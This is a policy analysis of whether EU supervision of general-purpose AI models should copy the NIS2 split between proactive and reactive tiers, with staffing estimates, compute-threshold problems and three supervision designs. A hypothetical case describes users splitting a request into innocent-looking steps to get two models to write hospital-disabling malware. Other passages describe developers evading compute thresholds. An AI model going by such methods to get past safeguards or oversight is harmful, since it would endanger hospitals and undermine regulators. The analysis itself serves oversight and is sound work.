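The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New York Times still put the unit at about 40 people in late September.

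Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for full enforcement of the rules, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, but the comparison is rough because people outside the unit also work on these models, for instance on copyright. Since August the office has had other work, such as supervising AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model.

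Forty people for a few dozen advanced models is generous compared with a national cybersecurity authority responsible for thousands of companies, but each model takes much longer to examine than a company. If half of the 40 work on checks for 200 days a year each, they have 4,000 working days. If there are 30 systemic-risk models, reading two Model Reports a year for each, at 20 working days per report, would take 1,200 of those days. The remaining 2,800 would be enough for nine full evaluations a year if each occupied five people for 60 days.

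| Staff | Days for checks | Days left after reading reports | Full evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 9 |
| 160 | 16,000 | 14,800 | 49 |

These durations and the number of models are assumptions. If they are right, the current unit could read everything providers send but would evaluate each model only about once every three years, by which time its developer would probably have replaced it. With 160 people, the office could evaluate every model more than once a year.

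In November, Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including how much computation a company used and how its model performed in tests. Verification does not always require a full evaluation. If two people could repeat one of a provider's reported tests in a week, the 2,800 days would allow 280 repeats a year, or about nine for each model.

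## Whether the NIS2 split would suit general-purpose AI models

If the EU copied the NIS2 split, the AI Office could no longer ask lower-tier providers for documents unless it had signs of a breach. Regular checks make sense for the upper tier. Barring regular checks in the lower tier would save little work, and the office might never hear about the most dangerous failures there.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to supervise AI models this way, so the comparison here is original, based on the two laws and on more general writing about AI supervision. The European Parliament's *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* compares the AI Act with NIS2, but mainly for organisations that both laws cover, such as a hospital that uses AI to manage patient data. It notes that the AI Act never refers to NIS2, and that such a hospital may have to report one incident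 twice, by different deadlines and possibly to different authorities.

### The case for copying the split

Regular checks are more realistic for a few dozen systemic-risk models than for thousands of electricity companies and hospitals. Bennett argues in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* that periodic inspections and standardised reports are not enough on their own for such a fast-moving industry, and that regulators should monitor individual companies continuously and get to know each one well. Forty officials could do that for a dozen developers, but not for thousands of organisations.

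Some of the possible harms are also permanent. An electricity supplier can rebuild a lost billing system, but no order from a regulator will undo the damage if thieves copy an advanced model's weights or somebody uses the model to make a dangerous pathogen. A reactive authority may have no evidence of a problem until the harm has happened. Wills adds in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that many of the gravest risks are still speculative, and argues that supervision lets a government watch for them without writing rigid rules too early.

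Smaller providers would benefit from being exempt from unprompted checks. If two engineers at a start-up spend two weeks answering a request for documents, they lose a combined 20 working days on the model. The AI Office could promise not to make such checks, but it could later change its mind. Wills warns that supervision may expand over time, adding to the burden on companies and distracting officials from the most serious risks. A legal bar on unprompted checks would prevent that expansion.

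A reactive tier would save the office little work, however. If 60 lower-tier providers each got one request a year and officials spent three days on each reply, the work would take 180 days, or less than 5% of the 4,000 working days a year that the office might have for checks. Spending three days on each of Germany's 21,000 important entities would take 63,000 days, a year's work for 315 officials. Workload is therefore a poor reason to create a reactive tier for general-purpose AI, although it was a good one under NIS2.

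The bar would not necessarily protect small companies either. NIS2 classifies organisations, but the AI Act classifies models, so a very large company's smaller models belong in the lower tier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. Under such a rule, the office could check all of a large developer's models unprompted and leave the start-up alone.

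### Fewer triggers

Important entities must report significant incidents, but providers of models below the systemic-risk tier don't have to. If the EU made supervision of the lower tier reactive and changed nothing else, the AI Office would lack these reports, which are the most predictable source of evidence that cybersecurity authorities have.

It would still receive complaints from companies that build on a model, tips from employees and requests from national authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a member of the public might also be able to complain to a national authority about a model, although nobody has yet confirmed that reading of the Act.

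Some incident reports would also arrive. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), describes a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing. If a lower-tier model inside one of these systems caused an incident, the report could reveal the problem, but it would go to a national authority, which would have to pass it on.

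Outsiders can also test many models themselves. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot will write malicious software, whereas outsiders can't tell whether an electricity company has tested its backups. In this respect, reactive supervision might work better for AI models than for cybersecurity.

However, an outsider's discovery might not count as a trigger. A lower-tier provider has no duty to test its model for dangerous abilities, so even conclusive proof that the model can help attack a hospital would not suggest a breach. The office would then have only the slower routes of designation and a panel alert. The EU could solve this by letting the office act on any sign of a serious risk, even one that does not suggest a breach.

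It could also require incident reports from the lower tier, though these would probably be less informative than they are under NIS2. A hospital knows when ransomware has locked its records, but the developer of a model used to help write the ransomware may never find out, especially if the attackers ran the model on their own computers. Under NIS2, the hospital must report the attack to a national cybersecurity body, not to the AI Office. If those bodies forwarded reports of attacks in which they suspected AI was used, the office would gain a source of triggers for reactive supervision with almost no extra work for developers.

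### Computation and danger

Company size, the measure NIS2 uses, is also an imperfect guide to a company's importance, but an authority can look up a company's staff and turnover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the existing rules provide no independent technical way to verify how much computation a developer used. A developer might also stay below the threshold by training its model on a stronger model's answers, adapting an existing model, or dividing the training into parts reported separately.

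Honest developers' models will drop below the threshold as their methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, an ability that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 8 × 10²⁴ about 16 months later. A model built then would be just as capable but would fall into the lower tier.

The threshold also does not count computation done after training. A model may solve harder problems if its user lets it work on them for longer, which takes more computation but no further training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither the EU's threshold nor the since-revoked American threshold of 10²⁶ operations attached any duty to such computation.

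The Commission can respond by adjusting the threshold or designating individual models, but designation depends on information. A government can see that an island has only one electricity supplier without inspecting the supplier, but a model's dangerous abilities may become apparent only when somebody tests it or reads the developer's own results. If the office could not ask for those results until it had evidence of a breach, it would have more trouble finding the models that belonged in the upper tier. As the threshold becomes less reliable, the office has more need to examine models below it.

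### Models that nobody can recall

The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model. This works well if customers reach the model through the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch it off or repair it for everyone at once. In that case, reactive supervision is less risky than it is for electricity companies, which each have to repair their own systems.

Reactive supervision works badly if the provider has published the model's weights. The provider can remove the weights from its website, but it can't delete the copies that thousands of people may already have downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to install it.

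Proactive supervision could prevent an irreversible release only if the office looked at the model before publication. A routine check six months after release would also come too late. The office has some chance of looking in time in the upper tier, because the developer must notify the Commission. In the lower tier, it may first hear of the model on the day of release.

How a company releases a model may therefore matter as much as the computation used to train it. A law could allow reactive supervision of lower-tier models that stay on the provider's servers, and require providers to give notice before they release the weights of models above some level of ability. The AI Act does nearly the opposite by exempting providers of open-source models in the lower tier from keeping technical documentation. One argument for the exemption is that independent researchers can examine an open model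 more thoroughly than a closed one, though they can start only once the weights are public.

### Audits without an agreed standard

An auditor of an electricity company can work from ISO 27001, but general-purpose AI models have no equivalent standard. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the EU's most detailed rules for these models are in the Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that have not signed it.

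The gap is partly scientific. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major set of AI rules defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets the definition. Two competent auditors could both find that a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts and still disagree about whether it passes. A standard could take years. When the European Parliament published its study, the EU had adopted only one cybersecurity certification scheme under its 2019 law, which built on an international standard about 30 years old.

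Some useful checks don't need a standard. Signatories of the code must say in advance which risks they consider unacceptable, so an auditor can check whether a company kept to its own limits. Officials can also repeat a test that the company reported and compare the results. NIS2 itself requires only "appropriate and proportionate" security, and authorities audit companies against that requirement.

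However, a company that sets its own limits can make them lenient. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that oversight based on what a company supplies can become a formality, and recommends observing how systems behave while running. Early audits of AI models should probably spend more time on the model than on the paperwork, even if auditors cannot yet pass or fail it.

### Two models with the same weakness

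Suppose company E trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and company F trains one with 8 × 10²⁴. Both sell access through their own servers. A user who breaks a request into a dozen innocent-looking steps can get either model to write software that shuts down a hospital's network, and neither company has tested for this. E's model is in the upper tier and F's is in the lower one, although both pose the same danger to the hospital.

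The table assumes that both models launch on the same day and shows when the AI Office could find out. In the last column, F keeps its present duties but the office needs a sign of a breach before it can act. E has no separate column for the split because the office could check it unprompted in either case.

| Time | E | F, present law | F, NIS2-style split |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | E notifies the Commission | No notification | No notification |
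| Month 1: no sign of trouble | Office can demand documents and test the model | Office can demand documents, and test the model if they are insufficient | **Office cannot demand either** |
| Month 3: office finds the weakness in E's model | Office can require E to reduce the risk | Office can ask F about its own testing | Probably no trigger, because the evidence concerns E |
| Month 6: a researcher shows the weakness in F's model | | Office can demand documents or consider designation | Panel alert or designation needed |
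| Month 9: attackers use both models against a hospital | E must report the incident if it learns of it | No duty to report | No duty to report |

The split would do the most damage in month 3. Once officials know how to get past E's safeguards, the obvious next step is to ask other developers whether the same method works on their models. Under present law, officials can send F a request that day if they need the information to assess F's compliance. F's technical documentation must describe its tests of the model and their results, so a question about missing tests should qualify.

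Under the split, a weakness in E's model would not count as information about F. The office could publish a warning, but F might not read it. Officials could perhaps open an ordinary account and try the trick on F's model, since NIS2 lets authorities use public information. If it worked, that would confirm the danger, but not that F had broken a rule.

If the EU copied NIS2 more completely, it would also give both tiers the same duties. F would then have to test its model, and the researcher's discovery in month 6 would give the office good reason to suspect that F had not done so, so it could act at once. But this would be a bad deal for a small developer like F, which would take on the expensive part of the upper tier's obligations in exchange for fewer unprompted questions.

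Present law does not guarantee that either model is safe. If the office can evaluate nine of 30 upper-tier models a year, E has a 30% chance of being evaluated in its first year. If an evaluation has a 50% chance of finding this weakness, the chance of discovery that year is about 15%. Under the procedural rules on the Future of Life Institute's website, the Commission can normally impose a fine for skipping E's tests until five years after the breach ends, so a late discovery could still be costly.

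The odds improve when many models share a weakness. If ten of the 30 had it, nine evaluations would have roughly an 80% chance of finding it at least once. One discovery could then help protect all the other affected models, including those in the lower tier, but only if the office is allowed to contact their developers.

The NIS2 split would make little difference if F had published its weights under an open-source licence. F would then have no duty to keep technical documentation, so even under present law the office would have little to demand in month 1 or month 3. A repaired version in month 6 would not stop anyone who had kept the old one from using it.

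### Three designs

The EU could supervise general-purpose models in several ways without adopting the NIS2 rule for the lower tier. The figures below assume, as before, that the AI Office has 2,800 working days a year left after reading providers' reports. A full evaluation takes 300 days and has a one in two chance of finding the weakness that E and F share. A short check takes 60 days and has a one in four chance. There are 30 upper-tier models and 60 lower-tier ones. These numbers are illustrative and leave out tips from researchers and customers.

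**Mandatory checks of the upper tier.** The office would have to examine every systemic-risk model once a year. Full evaluations would take 9,000 days, more than three times the days it has, but short checks would take 1,800. The chance of finding the weakness in E's model would be 25%. F's developers would benefit only if the office could then question them. The AI Act already allows such checks, so the main change would be to make them compulsory. A yearly schedule would suit AI models poorly because a developer may replace a model within months, so the law could instead require a check at each major release.

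**Incident reports and random checks in the lower tier.** Providers like F would have to report serious incidents, and the office would give a short check to 12 randomly chosen lower-tier models a year. The checks would take 720 days, and reading 50 incident reports at two days each would take another 100. F would have a one in five chance of being checked, and only a 5% chance overall that a check would reveal the weakness. Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch F. They are more useful for learning whether the computation threshold is in the right place, because they might find lower-tier models that are as dangerous as those above it. The EU would have to extend the reporting duty to lower-tier providers and let the office evaluate their models even when their documents are complete.

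**Discretion without fixed supervisory tiers.** Officials would decide whom to check and how closely, as bank supervisors do. Wills favours broad discretion for supervisors of advanced AI developers, with powers to interview employees, observe meetings and delay a launch. He would still use a threshold, such as training computation, to decide which developers must submit to supervision, so covering both E and F would go further than he proposes. With nine full evaluations a year, which would take 2,700 days in total, the chance of finding the weakness in E's model would be 15% if officials chose at random and higher if they chose well. They could then turn to F immediately.

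They could also choose badly or do nothing. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may defer too much to companies that could offer them much higher salaries, or may use their discretion arbitrarily. His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, notes that supervisors sometimes have real power with limited accountability. Companies would also find it harder to know what the office expected of them.

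| Design | Working days a year | Chance of finding E's weakness | Chance of finding F's weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short check of every upper-tier model | 1,800 | 25% | 25% if the office may question F afterwards, otherwise none |
| Incident reports and 12 random checks in the lower tier | 820 | 5%, by questioning E after a discovery at F | 5% |
| Discretion, with nine full evaluations | 2,700 | 15% if officials choose at random | 15%, by questioning F after a discovery at E |

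The table assumes that a company asked about a known weakness will look for it and answer honestly. If so, F is more likely to learn of its weakness through a check on E than through a check on F itself. Short checks also do better than full evaluations in the table, but that would change if they mostly missed weaknesses as well hidden as this one.

Combining the mandatory checks with the lower-tier measures would take 2,620 days and raise the chance of finding the weakness in either model to about 29%. The office would have 180 days left, too few for one full evaluation. If another company then disclosed that its agents had broken into somebody's network, officials would have to investigate with almost no spare staff or postpone checks required by law. With its present staff, the office would do better with a smaller compulsory programme, perhaps a short check of each developer's most capable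 model, and the freedom to decide how to use the remaining days based on the evidence.
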